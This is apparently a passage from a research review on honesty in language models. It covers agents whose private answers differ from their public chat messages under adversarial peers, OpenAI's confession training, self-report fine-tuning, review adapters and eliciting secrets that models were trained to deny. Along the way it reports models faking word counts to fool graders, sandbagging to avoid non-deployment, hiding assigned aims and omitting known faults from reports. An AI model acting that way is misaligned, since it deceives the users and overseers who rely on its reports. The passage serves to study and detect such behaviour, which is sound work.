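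Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, judge whether answers had been adapted to a preference. Given both the answer and the trace, it reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73. The trace added only 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and nothing detectable when the cue came from a tool. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker judge, did better with the trace in every condition, but by less than 0.03. So most of what either judge could detect was already visible in the conversation and the answer.

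## Agents that answer differently in private and in a group

Researchers can compare a model's answer with its reasoning trace. They can also compare it with the answer the model gives to the same question in a separate call that nobody else in the conversation sees. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Believed but Not Said* with groups of AI agents, all copies of one model talking in a shared chat. Developers build such groups partly because they hope the agents will catch each other's mistakes.

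### Ten agents and a false answer

In each run, ten agents discuss one factual question, such as where the Dutch painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, for 16 rounds. Every agent posts one message per round, in an order that changes each round, and sees the messages from the last five rounds. Zero, one or three of the agents are adversaries, instructed to argue confidently for a particular false answer without inventing sources. The others have a name, a profession and instructions to talk naturally, but no warning that another agent may be arguing for a false answer.

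After each round, the researchers ask every ordinary agent the question in a separate call. The prompt includes the last five rounds of chat, and the reply never enters the chat. Another model labels this private answer as true, false, mixed or uncertain. Without seeing the private answer, it also labels the agent's public message as endorsing, rejecting, hedging on or ignoring the false claim. A second judge relabelled 200 private answers and agreed with the first on 87.5% of them.

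The experiment covered six models and 143 questions. For each question, the researchers chose a false answer of the right type, such as another city, that a separate model almost never gave unprompted. With no adversary, 0.6% of ordinary agents privately gave the false answer after the last round. One adversary raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%.

Knowing the answer beforehand did little to keep some models from giving it up. On one set of questions, Tencent's HY3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B each knew 85% of the answers before the discussion. With three adversaries, HY3 gave up 25% of those answers and GPT-OSS-120B gave up 80%.

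Having more peers did not reliably help either. On a smaller set of questions, 45.6% of agents alone with one adversary ended on the false answer, compared with 39.3% in a group of ten, a difference that could be due to chance. Group size had opposite effects on different models. GPT-OSS-120B ended on the false answer much more often alone (83.3%) than in the group (45.9%), while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so much more often in the group (70.7%) than alone (46.7%).

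### What a reader of the chat would miss

With three adversaries, the private answer was false in 51.6% of turns, but the public message endorsed the false claim in only 19.7%. A turn is one message from an ordinary agent, and these figures include only turns after an adversary had spoken. The table lists each combination of private answer and public message with Huang and colleagues' name for it. Each percentage is a share of the turns in its column.

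| Public message | Private answer true | Private answer false |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the false claim | Robust correction (61.9%) | Inconsistent (7.4%) |
| Hedges | Social accommodation | Hidden infection (21.2%) |
| Ignores the claim | Silent knower | Hidden infection (36.6%) |
| Endorses the false claim | Performative endorsement (2.3%) | Full infection (34.3%) |

Agents that kept the true answer in private almost never endorsed the false one, but in more than a third of their turns they hedged or stayed silent instead of correcting it. Agents with a false private answer endorsed it about a third of the time.

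In one run with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the adversaries claimed that van de Cappelle came from Orchies, although the correct answer is Amsterdam. Before the second round, an agent called Grace had already answered "Orchies" in private. In the chat, Grace said that many of the others had come across Amsterdam, acknowledged two adversaries' confidence in Orchies, and asked what might explain the discrepancy. Someone reading only the chat would have thought Grace was undecided, but after the round Grace again answered "Orchies" in private and commented that many sources wrongly name Amsterdam.

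Part of the gap has a simpler explanation than the concealment suggested by the term "hidden infection". Agents were asked for an answer in private, but nothing in the chat required one. Their instructions encouraged them to compare what others had said and ask follow-up questions, as Grace did. Huang and colleagues reply that agents with the true answer rejected the false claim in 61.9% of turns under the same conditions, far more often than agents with the false answer endorsed it. But an agent that disagrees with a repeated claim has something to add, while one that agrees may have nothing. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their judge may miss implicit endorsements. The gap matters to someone monitoring the chat whatever its cause, but it is weak evidence that the agents were concealing their answers.

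Public messages helped predict private changes. Some agents spoke first in a round while they still had the true answer. Of those that endorsed the false claim, 27.8% gave the false answer after the round, compared with 1.8% of those that corrected it. Because these agents spoke first, no other agent's message in that round could have led them to endorse the claim. But the researchers did not control what the agents wrote, so endorsing the claim may have been a sign that an agent was already unsure, rather than the cause of its change.

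The false answer also seemed to spread between ordinary agents. The chance that an agent would switch to it in a given round rose from 9% when no other ordinary agent had switched to 66% when five or more had. Some of this increase may come from differences between questions, because on questions where agents are easily misled, more agents will have already switched and more will switch in each round.

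### Compliance and private acceptance

In social psychology, compliance means agreeing in public without changing one's own view, and private acceptance means that one's own view changes too. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines in a group whose other members gave an obviously wrong answer, and many gave the same answer. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) describes the two causes of conformity that Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished in 1955. Under normative influence, people conform to be accepted or to avoid conflict. Under informational influence, they treat other people's answers as evidence, which can lead to private acceptance.

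Most earlier studies that asked language models for both public and private answers found compliance. In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave groups of five GPT-3.5 agents different nationalities and had them discuss questions from international opinion polls, such as whether Ukraine should join the European Union. They asked each agent privately for its opinion before and after the discussion. Many agents that had voiced a different view in the discussion returned to their original opinion afterwards, though many others' opinions had changed.

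In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss decisions such as whether to promote a colleague. At each turn, an agent gave both a public reply and an off-the-record one that the other agent would never see. When the prompt gave an agent no special reason to agree, its two replies supported different decisions in 2.8% of cases. This rose to 39.9% when agreeing was useful to the agent, for example because it owed the other agent a favour or needed its support. In one off-the-record reply, an agent said it had sided with the committee partly out of respect for its sponsor's influence, although it considered the evidence for the promotion insufficient. The rate varied widely between models, from about 9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to more than 90% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

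*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) reports the highest rates of public conformity. In groups of 20 agents, the prompts told 16 that they privately opposed a policy, such as a five-day return to the office, and four that they supported it. Across eight models, 64 to 94% of the opponents' public statements did not oppose the policy. The opponents' prompts also asked them to fit in and described the policy as popular. Without those two elements, the range was still 52 to 92%.

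This experiment could not have detected private acceptance, because the prompt assigned the private view and the researchers asked about it only before the discussion. YS counted neutral statements as conformity because the agent had not voiced its opposition, whereas Huang and colleagues counted similar statements as failures to endorse the false claim. A noncommittal message therefore looks like public conformity in one experiment and like a hidden change of mind in the other. Some of the contrast between the two results may arise because agents in both experiments often avoid taking sides in a group chat.

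The type of question probably explains more of the contrast. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues, like YS, gave their agents a reason to hold one view and a social reason to express another. Normative influence operates in that setting, and compliance is its natural result. Huang and colleagues asked factual questions and gave the agents no view to defend or relationship to protect, so the agents could treat each other's messages mainly as evidence. Under Deutsch and Gerard's distinction, we would expect private acceptance in that case.

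Huang and colleagues compare their result with research on minorities. In human groups, a majority mostly produces compliance, while a persistent minority changes private judgements more than public behaviour. Three adversaries among ten agents are a minority. If about a fifth of the other seven agents' messages endorse the claim, four or five of the ten agents support it in a typical round. But when the researchers later asked the agents what the group had concluded, 61.5% named the false answer. Many of the agents therefore seem to have mistaken the adversaries' view for the group's, which makes the comparison with minority influence less convincing.

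Whether a model conforms also depends on how plausible the suggested answer is. According to *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the models it tested readily conformed to answers close to their own and hardly at all to answers far from them. It made little difference whether five or ten other participants gave the answer. The high rates in Huang and colleagues' experiment may therefore depend on its use of plausible false answers, such as another city for a question about a birthplace.

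### What a private answer measures

The same model gives the private and public answers, but from different prompts. The discussion doesn't change the model's parameters, so an agent that knew the painter's birthplace at the start would presumably give it again if the researchers removed the chat from its prompt. Huang and colleagues therefore use "private belief" to mean the answer an agent gives from its current context. They tested three other explanations for the false private answers.

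Timing could explain some of the difference between agents' messages and their private answers. The researchers asked the private question after the round, so an agent might have spoken while it still had the true answer, then changed its mind because of a later message. But in 87.7% of the turns with a false answer after the round, the agent had also given the false answer before it. The researchers also compared the first speaker's message with its private answer from before the round, and the last speaker's message with its private answer from after it, since no other message came between them. Agents with a false private answer still hedged on or ignored the claim in 54 to 56% of these turns, compared with 57.8% of all turns.

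The agents might also have been summarising the discussion, since the prompt told them to use both their knowledge and what the group had discussed. Or they might have been repeating their own earlier messages to stay consistent. The researchers could test both explanations without running the discussions again. For a sample of the questions, they put the saved chats back into the prompt and changed the instruction:

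| What the researchers asked for | Agents giving the false answer |
|---|---|
| An answer based on knowledge and the discussion (original) | 58.8% |
| The answer the agent itself believes | 53.1% |
| The same, without showing which messages were the agent's own | 53.9% |
| The answer on which the group settled | 61.5% |

When asked what they themselves believed, agents kept 86.4% of their false answers and returned to the true one in 9.1% of cases. Hiding which messages were their own made almost no difference. Of the agents that named the false answer as the group's conclusion, 13.7% gave the true answer as their own, so agents could distinguish their own answer from the group's. The wording of the question lowered the share of false answers from 69.8% to 54.8% for Gemma 4 but made almost no difference for Mistral Small 3.2.

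These checks make it unlikely that the agents were only summarising, but all four versions of the question still included the recent chat, in which the adversaries repeatedly named the false answer. An agent might give that answer in private because it accepted the claim as evidence, or because the repetition made the name the most likely continuation of the text. Probes on the activations might help to separate these explanations by showing whether the true answer still scored higher than the false one while the model wrote the false one. Huang and colleagues had only text, so we cannot tell from their results whether the agents still held the true answer internally.

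Another experiment shows how much the result can depend on how researchers ask. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) put agents on a simulated hiring panel. Each agent had private notes about two candidates, and the panel could identify the better candidate only by combining the notes. In every round, each agent publicly named a candidate and could share one note. The researchers asked for each agent's private choice in a separate call based on the same information.

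Mansuri and colleagues counted a round as withholding if an agent had privately preferred another candidate but publicly named the majority's choice. If its private answer in that round had also moved to the majority's choice, they counted the round as internalisation too, which corresponds to private acceptance. They then compared this method with asking for both choices in a single reply. In a single reply, the private choice had often not yet moved, so the same round counted only as withholding. The agents therefore seemed to accept the majority's view under the first method, but only to comply with it when they gave both choices together. This difference between methods was larger in weaker models.

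The panel experiment also helps to interpret the gap that Huang and colleagues found. In a follow-up with four models, public and private choices differed noticeably only in GPT-4o-mini. Every public message on the panel had to name a candidate, while agents in Huang and colleagues' chats could avoid answering. The tasks differ in other ways, but this suggests that much of the gap in the chats could disappear if each message had to end with an answer.

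Whether agents comply or accept also affects whether a group can recover from a mistake. Mansuri and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of a group in which almost everyone has the wrong answer. Let c be the chance that an agent who disagrees with the visible majority withholds its view, and a the chance that it then adopts the majority's answer as its own. Let γ be the net rate at which visible disagreement leads agents to the correct answer. In each round, the number of agents with the correct answer is multiplied by

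1 + (1 − c)γ − ca.

The number grows only if c is below γ/(γ + a). For example, if γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the group can recover as long as agents withhold less than about 55% of the time. If agents only comply, a is 0 and the threshold rises to 1, so the group can recover unless everyone withholds every time. In experiments with nine language models, discussion helped less the further a group's withholding rate was above its threshold. This held on the panel task and two of the three other benchmarks. Models that reason before answering withheld less but adopted the majority's answer more often, so their groups could still get stuck.

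Mansuri and colleagues, like Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues, can show that a model's answer changes with the audience or the wording of the request. Neither group treats private answers as beliefs, and the finding does not require the private answer to be the truer one.

### Telling a model who will see its answer

The private questions in these experiments differed from the public ones in several ways, including the audience, the wording and sometimes the form of the reply. Bito et al. changed only one sentence. They told a model that it was in a meeting of 20 people who had to choose a banana or an apple to display in a room. The model had a stated preference for one fruit, and the colleagues it had consulted all preferred the other. The sentence that changed said either that the model's vote was secret or that the whole group would see its name and vote.

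Four of the six models voted with their colleagues more often when the ballot was public. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the public ballot alone, but conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama 3.1 8B did not conform under any condition. The public ballot gave the models no better evidence, since there is no correct fruit and the colleagues' opinions were the same in both versions, so the result suggests something like normative influence.

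Unlike a person at such a meeting, the model has no reputation to lose. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that none of these agents has ever been able to affect what another gains or loses by conforming, and it treats the stakes as emulated. Human writing contains many descriptions of people giving way in meetings, and a model trained on it may continue the text in the same way. The same explanation would cover the off-the-record replies about sponsors and favours, which could be the model's prediction of what a person in that role would write in confidence.

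A small exploratory test in 2026 looked at disclosure to users instead of conformity to a group. Four models each received eight requests that called for a reservation, such as a question with a false premise or one that nobody could answer with certainty. Each model answered every request twice, for a total of 16 runs per model, and could also write in a notebook that only researchers would read. Two judge models looked for runs where the notebook contained the reservation but the reply did not. They agreed on five such runs for GPT-4o, two for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.

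For example, GPT-4o wrote in an advertisement that a herbal supplement helps manage anxiety and insomnia. In the notebook, it wrote that it had avoided calling the supplement a cure, for regulatory and ethical reasons. When the researchers gave it a follow-up task, GPT-4o revised its answer in four of five cases, which suggests that the notes had some connection with its later behaviour. Gemini revised neither of its two answers. In a larger set of questions, such cases appeared only for financial and relationship advice, not for medical questions or questions about earlier conversations.

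These numbers are too small to rank the models. Because each request appeared twice, GPT-4o's five cases could come from as few as three requests. The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, two of the models tested. In another part of the study, GPT-4o was noticeably lenient when judging its own replies. The notebook may also have prompted reservations the models would not otherwise have produced, so a note does not prove that a model had the reservation in mind when it wrote its reply.

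In separate runs without the notebook, the researchers told the models that their reply would go to the user, to a supervisor or to nobody but the researchers. This had little effect on how often any of the four models disclosed a reservation. The user's supposed preferences mattered more. Gemini disclosed its reservations in 13 of 16 runs under normal conditions, but in only two when the prompt said that the user preferred short answers and would penalise hedging. GPT-4o's disclosures fell from 14 runs to 10 when the user supposedly wanted confident answers.

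The weak effect of the audience fits earlier experiments in which telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning barely changed what they disclosed, but it contrasts with the effect of the public ballot. One possible reason for the contrast is that the choice of fruit was arbitrary, so slight pressure could change it, whereas a false premise gives a model a reason to object regardless of who is reading. However, with 16 runs per condition, the notebook study could easily have missed a modest effect of the audience.

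## A separate output in which the model admits faults

Users couldn't see the models' notes in that test's notebook, but nobody had trained the models to write honest notes there. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to be honest in a private channel. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request, it receives a system message requesting a second output, called the confession. There, the model has to list every explicit and implicit instruction that applied, assess whether its answer followed each one, and note anything it was unsure about.

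In OpenAI's example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its reasoning trace that it might not get the counts exactly right. It then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could fool a careless grader. In the confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

### Why an admission should pay

Reinforcement learning usually gives an answer one reward that combines correctness, style, helpfulness and other qualities. If admitting a fault lowers that reward, training discourages the model from admitting it. OpenAI therefore uses a separate reward model that scores only the confession, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a programming test keeps the reward for passing it and can earn a second one by admitting that it cheated.

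Suppose the confession earns one point if its grader accepts it. Let h be the chance that the grader accepts a true admission, and d the chance that it accepts a false denial. The expected reward is then R + h for admitting the fault and R + d for denying it. R is the same in both cases, so admitting the fault has the higher expected reward whenever h is greater than d.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI researchers expect this to hold. Their example is a coding task where the model has a 10% chance of solving the problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward. A false denial might also fool the confession grader half the time. But the model can show exactly how it cheated, and admitting to it has a higher expected reward than denying it if the grader confirms the admission more than half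 the time. Checking one fault that the model has pointed out is also easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

The grader can therefore make mistakes, but it must also reject false admissions. Otherwise the model could earn the reward by admitting to everything, much as models told to disclose hints reported hints that did not exist. A further condition applies when the model is unsure. If it puts the probability of a fault at p, and the grader accepts true denials with probability k and false admissions with probability f, admitting the fault pays when

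p(h − d) > (1 − p)(k − f).

With invented values of 0.9 for h and k, 0.5 for d and 0.3 for f, the model should admit only faults that it considers more than 60% likely. If the grader accepted 10% of false denials instead of 50%, the threshold would fall to 43%. A grader that is easy to fool therefore discourages the model from admitting faults it is unsure about, though OpenAI's format reduces this problem by giving credit for listing uncertainties.

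OpenAI's grader has no ground truth about whether the answer broke an instruction. The method assumes that a true account backed by evidence is easier to produce than a false one the grader will accept. This is plausible for a faked word count, which the grader can check, but less so for a hidden motive, which may leave no evidence in the text.

### How often the model confessed

OpenAI tested the model on tasks unlike those in its training, designed to provoke it to cheat, scheme, break instructions and invent facts. On average, the probability that the model failed to comply and then did not confess was 4.4%. Read literally, this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model complied. If the model had failed to comply in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have left 22% of those failures unconfessed. OpenAI does not give an average for false admissions. Barak and colleagues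 report that when the bad behaviour had not occurred, the model usually denied it or did not mention it even before this training, which changed the result little.

In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to fool the grader with false word counts, so its answers seemed to improve while they got worse. Its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly 100% of its failures. This supports the argument that the same weak grader can reward cheating in an answer and honesty in a confession, at least when the fault is easy to check once someone points it out.

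The benefit of training was less clear in the other tests. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. The main change was that the model more often said the bad behaviour had made it fail an objective, where before it had been unsure whether the behaviour had occurred. That looks more like an improvement in how thoroughly the model reviews its answer than in its honesty. The tests put pressure on the model to misbehave in its answer, which is different from pressure to deny the misbehaviour afterwards.

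Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. The model was told in its prompt that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, it admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider these cases borderline. But a developer who knows the right answers can already see which ones the model got wrong, and would mainly need the confession to learn why.

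The researchers also gave the confessions to a second model that monitors behaviour. When the monitor had to detect whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, it often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning trace, though confessions helped in some cases. Confessions are meant to report broken instructions, and following a hint may not break any. A reasoning trace can reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

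OpenAI called the method a proof of concept that it had not trained at large scale. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues were still planning larger-scale training. They hope to add confessions to all the environments used to train production models, so that models don't learn to be honest only in obvious safety tests.

### Faults a model misses and faults it hides

According to OpenAI, almost all of the missed admissions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Rewarding a model for honesty gives it no reason to hide a fault, but cannot make it report one it has not detected.

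To show that a model hid a fault, researchers need evidence that it knew about the fault. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of cheating agents, counts an agent as having known only if it recognised the conflict with its instructions in its reasoning. Two judge models must also agree that its report to the user omitted or misrepresented the conflict. This standard can miss concealment because reasoning traces are often incomplete.

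Asking directly is another way to find out what a model can detect. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) used logs of an agent's work in which a tool accepted a query but never returned the results. The user's last question could be answered only with those results. gpt-5.6-sol answered yes for all 110 logs when asked whether any data was missing. But when it was given 100 of these logs and answered the user's question instead, 73 of its answers did not mention the missing data. Adding "Be honest in your response." reduced that number to nine, though most answers still used the incomplete data and added a caveat.

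As with the hints, finding the fault when asked does not prove that the model hid it in those 73 answers. A confession prompt that covers each instruction in turn could help even an honest model notice such faults.

Rocchia also had the model attach a structured record to its answer, with a section for unresolved matters. In the second of two runs, the model mentioned the missing data in the record in 30 of 100 cases. It also mentioned it in the answer in all 30, so readers learned nothing about the missing data from the record that they couldn't learn from the answer. The model had no training in writing honest records and produced the record together with the answer, so this was not a test of confessions. But the result does suggest that a separate place for admissions is not enough without training or a more specific question.

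### Learning from simple mistakes

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried a simpler method, self-report fine-tuning. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about 385 school-level questions. Each question appeared once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. The training covered both the first answer and the honest reply, so the model learned to give wrong answers as well as to admit them.

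The researchers then tested the model on four long tasks in which the system prompt gave it a second aim and told it to keep that aim secret. In one, it had to arrange travel while booking only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden aim. The fine-tuned model nearly always did, and it admitted to a hidden aim it didn't have in at most 1% of cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden aims admitted with the share of admissions that are true, was 0.98. When questioned further, the fine-tuned model revealed 28 to 100% of the details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. The researchers also gave the model a harmless decoy aim that it could confess instead, but this made no difference in three of the four tasks.

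Training on admissions of factual mistakes thus carried over to admissions of hidden aims. But the aim was written in the model's prompt, so the experiment tests whether a model is willing to disclose something it can read, not whether it has access to its internal state. The model may also have admitted the aim partly because fine-tuning made it less obedient to system instructions, one of which was to keep the aim secret. When system and user instructions conflicted, the fine-tuned model followed the system instruction 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this drop in obedience contributed to the admissions but was probably not the main cause.

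When the researchers supplied the wrong answers and trained the model only to admit them, it revealed no details of its hidden aims. They also used difficult questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to call these answers wrong mostly removed the effect on revealing hidden aims, while training it to call them right restored much of it. The benefit seems to come from teaching the model to report what it believes, even when that belief is false.

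In a 2026 follow-up, Chaurasia, Tan and Li found a serious cost. They took factual questions that GPT-4.1 could normally answer and retested it after different kinds of self-report training:

| Training | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 9% |
| Original method | 43% |
| Admitting wrong answers the model would never choose | 48% |
| Admitting the model's own mistakes | 11% |

Training on the model's own mistakes almost removed the damage, but the honesty carried over much less well. In one test, the system prompt told the model to defend an answer and conceal any error. The model trained on answers it would never choose admitted an error 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the model trained on its own mistakes, the difference was five points.

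The strength of the model's belief in its own mistakes might explain part of this, but not all of it. A model that believes its mistakes would be learning to contradict itself, yet using mistakes it rarely made worked no better than using ones it made most of the time. Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the original method is suitable for auditing but not for training a model that people will use.

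### A reporter that is off while the model answers

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) avoids this drawback with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The main model writes its answer with the adapter off. A program then switches the adapter on and adds an instruction to review the answer honestly. The model writes a review ending in "PASS" or "FAIL", and the program deletes the review before the conversation continues. Training the adapter therefore cannot change the main model's answers.

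This also solves a problem that Blandfort and Pawar found when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training changed that behaviour, so the models partly described how they had behaved before it.

To create training examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote two system prompts for each task, one neutral and one likely to cause a fault such as flattery. It then reviewed each answer knowing which prompt had produced it, which a reader of the answer alone would not know. The full collection had 28,321 examples from several models and covered 11 kinds of fault.

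The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in a reward model and to deny doing so. Half of the answers contained such a fault. "Same model" in the table means this version of Llama.

| Reviewer | Adapter on while processing the answer | Faulty answers detected | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, no adapter | – | 0.0% | 100.0% |
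| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | – | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| Same model, adapter trained on ordinary Llama's answers | Yes | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Same model, adapter trained on its own answers | Yes | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Same model, adapter trained on ordinary Llama's answers | No | 78.0% | 91.5% |
| Same model, adapter trained on its own answers | No | 96.6% | 78.0% |

In the two best versions, the model processed the whole conversation again with the adapter on, which changed its activations. In the last two, the reviewer used the activations that the main model computed while answering, and its average accuracy fell from 96.0% to 84.8% and 87.3%. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the adapter works better when it can learn to strengthen signs of misconduct as it processes the answer. They trained each version only once, but the best results did not require the original activations.

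Some reviews named the bias that the model had exploited, such as a preference for answers that give a country's population in brackets. Ordinary Llama could not have known about these biases because they were invented. But once a model has learned about a bias, it can recognise the same pattern in anyone's text. To find out how much of the lead comes from knowing the biases, researchers could give ordinary Llama the list of them and the same adapter training.

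Dietz and colleagues estimated how much the reports depend on self-knowledge, using the smaller model Gemma 3 12B. They swapped the system prompts so that an answer written under a biased prompt appeared with a neutral one, and vice versa. This lowered accuracy by 9.2 percentage points when Gemma had trained on and reviewed its own answers, and by 4.5 points when it had trained on and reviewed Qwen's. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to Gemma's knowledge of its original reasoning. However, the estimate is rough because the two sets of answers may also differ in how much the system prompt helps a reviewer.

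The adapter generalised well to most kinds of fault it wasn't trained on, but not to invented statistics. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may make up a number without representing it as false. If so, this is another fault the model doesn't know about, so more honest reporting would not reveal it.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, asked the same Llama model general questions about its behaviour instead of having it review answers. They added an adapter that had learned to make many different models describe habits that researchers had trained into them. With the adapter, the model described 16 of its 52 trained behaviours, compared with two without it, but it never stated its central aim of getting high reward scores. Recognising a bias in an answer may be easier than describing the bias with no answer to review.

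### Self-knowledge or a second reading

A model can write a correct confession just by rereading its answer. For example, it can count the words in a letter, as any other reader could. OpenAI reports that confessions still work when the model answers without a reasoning trace, so the model is not merely repeating the trace. But it can still reread the request and the answer.

Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model also has access to the activations from when it wrote the answer. But a network with the same parameters computes essentially the same activations from the same text, no matter who wrote it, so a fresh copy given the full transcript has the same information. Access to these activations therefore does not by itself distinguish self-knowledge from rereading. Li and colleagues had their fine-tuned model answer questions about transcripts that the original GPT-4.1 had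 written, as if they were its own. It detected hidden aims almost as well as before, though it recovered fewer details.

A model can judge its own work less accurately when it reviews that work in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate whether their code was correct. When the code appeared in a new conversation as part of the user's message, the ratings separated working from faulty code with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated code from its previous turn and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in one reply. In another test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Khullar and colleagues did not test models trained to confess, and such training might reduce the bias.

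*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Llama 3.3 70B off topic by changing its activations, it corrected itself in 2 to 3% of cases. As a control, they gave the beginning of the off-topic text to the same model without changing its activations. It corrected itself in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, so reading the text was sometimes enough to trigger a correction.

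To test confessions for privileged access, researchers could have two models review both their own answers and each other's, then compare the models' average accuracy on their own answers with their average accuracy on each other's, as in tests where models predict their own and each other's errors. This would also cancel out any difference in how hard the two models' answers are to review. Both reviewers would need to see the same text, including any reasoning trace. Barak and colleagues proposed comparing confessions about a model's own transcripts with confessions about another model's, but had not yet done so.

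Even a positive result could occur because a model is better at interpreting its own style. A stricter test would use concept injection. For example, researchers could push the activations towards flattery while the model processes a fixed answer, and stop before the confession. If the model then admitted to flattery more often than after an unrelated injection of the same size, the text could not explain the difference. The choice of model matters here because *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B, the basis of the main adapter experiment, introspects unreliably.

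## Models trained to deny what they know

When a confession leaves out a fault, researchers often can't tell whether the model knew about it. To avoid this, they can train a model to know something specific and deny knowing it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models this way and compared methods for uncovering the hidden knowledge.

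### Three kinds of secret

- Three versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B play a guessing game about a secret word: "gold", "moon" or "flag". They give hints but never say the word. It doesn't appear in their training conversations either, so they had to infer it from the hints.
- Llama 3.3 70B receives an ordinary question and a second instruction in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The model follows both but never reveals what the coded instruction says.
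- Two more versions of Gemma learned the user's gender from 500 answers that suited either a woman or a man. For example, one learned to recommend 18 mg of iron a day and the other 8 mg. When users ask what their gender is, both reply that they cannot tell.

The researchers checked that the models used their secrets. For the gender secret, they wrote 400 two-option questions whose right answer depended on whether the user was a woman or a man. On tests like this, the trained models did about as well as the original models did when given the secret in the prompt.

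A smaller model then acted as the auditor. It was told what kind of secret to look for, read one question and the reply, and guessed the secret. In some trials it also received the output of a method for drawing out the secret. The table shows results for questions that asked for the secret directly. The figures are percentages of correct guesses, except for the coded instruction. For that secret, the figure is the score of the best of five guesses, which GPT-4 rated from 0 to 100 for similarity to the real instruction.

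| What the auditor saw besides the question and reply | Secret word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Words that a middle layer favours (logit lens) | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Words whose vectors resemble the activations | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Descriptions of active features | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Output of the best text-only method | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

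The most successful text-only methods have the model continue a text instead of answering a question as the assistant. For all three secrets, the best of them beat every method that reads activations, though no method worked well for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because training had strongly suppressed the word itself.

The ranking was different in an earlier draft, where reading activations seemed to work very well for the secret word. The researchers had trained those models without unrelated conversations, which biased their activations towards the secret. When they added ten times as much ordinary chat to the training data, most of the apparent advantage disappeared.

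### Where the secret shows

Activations were more useful when a model was using its secret. When the guessing-game models gave hints, the auditor named the word 42.1% of the time from the hints alone and 84.0% of the time with the logit lens. The same readings from the original Gemma lowered the auditor's success to 19.4%, so the useful signal came from the trained models. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) reports that when a model from an earlier set gave hints about "smile", the logit lens showed a clear peak for that word around layers 30 to 37, although the model never said it.

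A model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the word is often missing from the activations during a refusal, which would explain the low scores in the table. Failing to find the word during a denial is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know it.

The denials were even less informative. Models that refused to name the word still gave hints from which a 4-billion-parameter auditor could often guess it. The gender models revealed their secret when they continued a text. The auditor's accuracy averaged 97.7% across the two versions, so it must have been right at least 95% of the time for each. The versions differ only in whether their training answers suited a woman or a man, so the continuations were correct and also depended on the planted knowledge. That makes them faithful reports, unlike the models' direct answers.

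Text-only methods may not always work better. The models learned their denials from a few hundred to 5,000 examples, mostly replies to direct requests, and the habit may not extend to other kinds of text. More thorough training might extend it. But a developer who asked each model one question and accepted the answer would have missed all three secrets, and could have found two of them by other means without access to any activations.

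### Models that read activations

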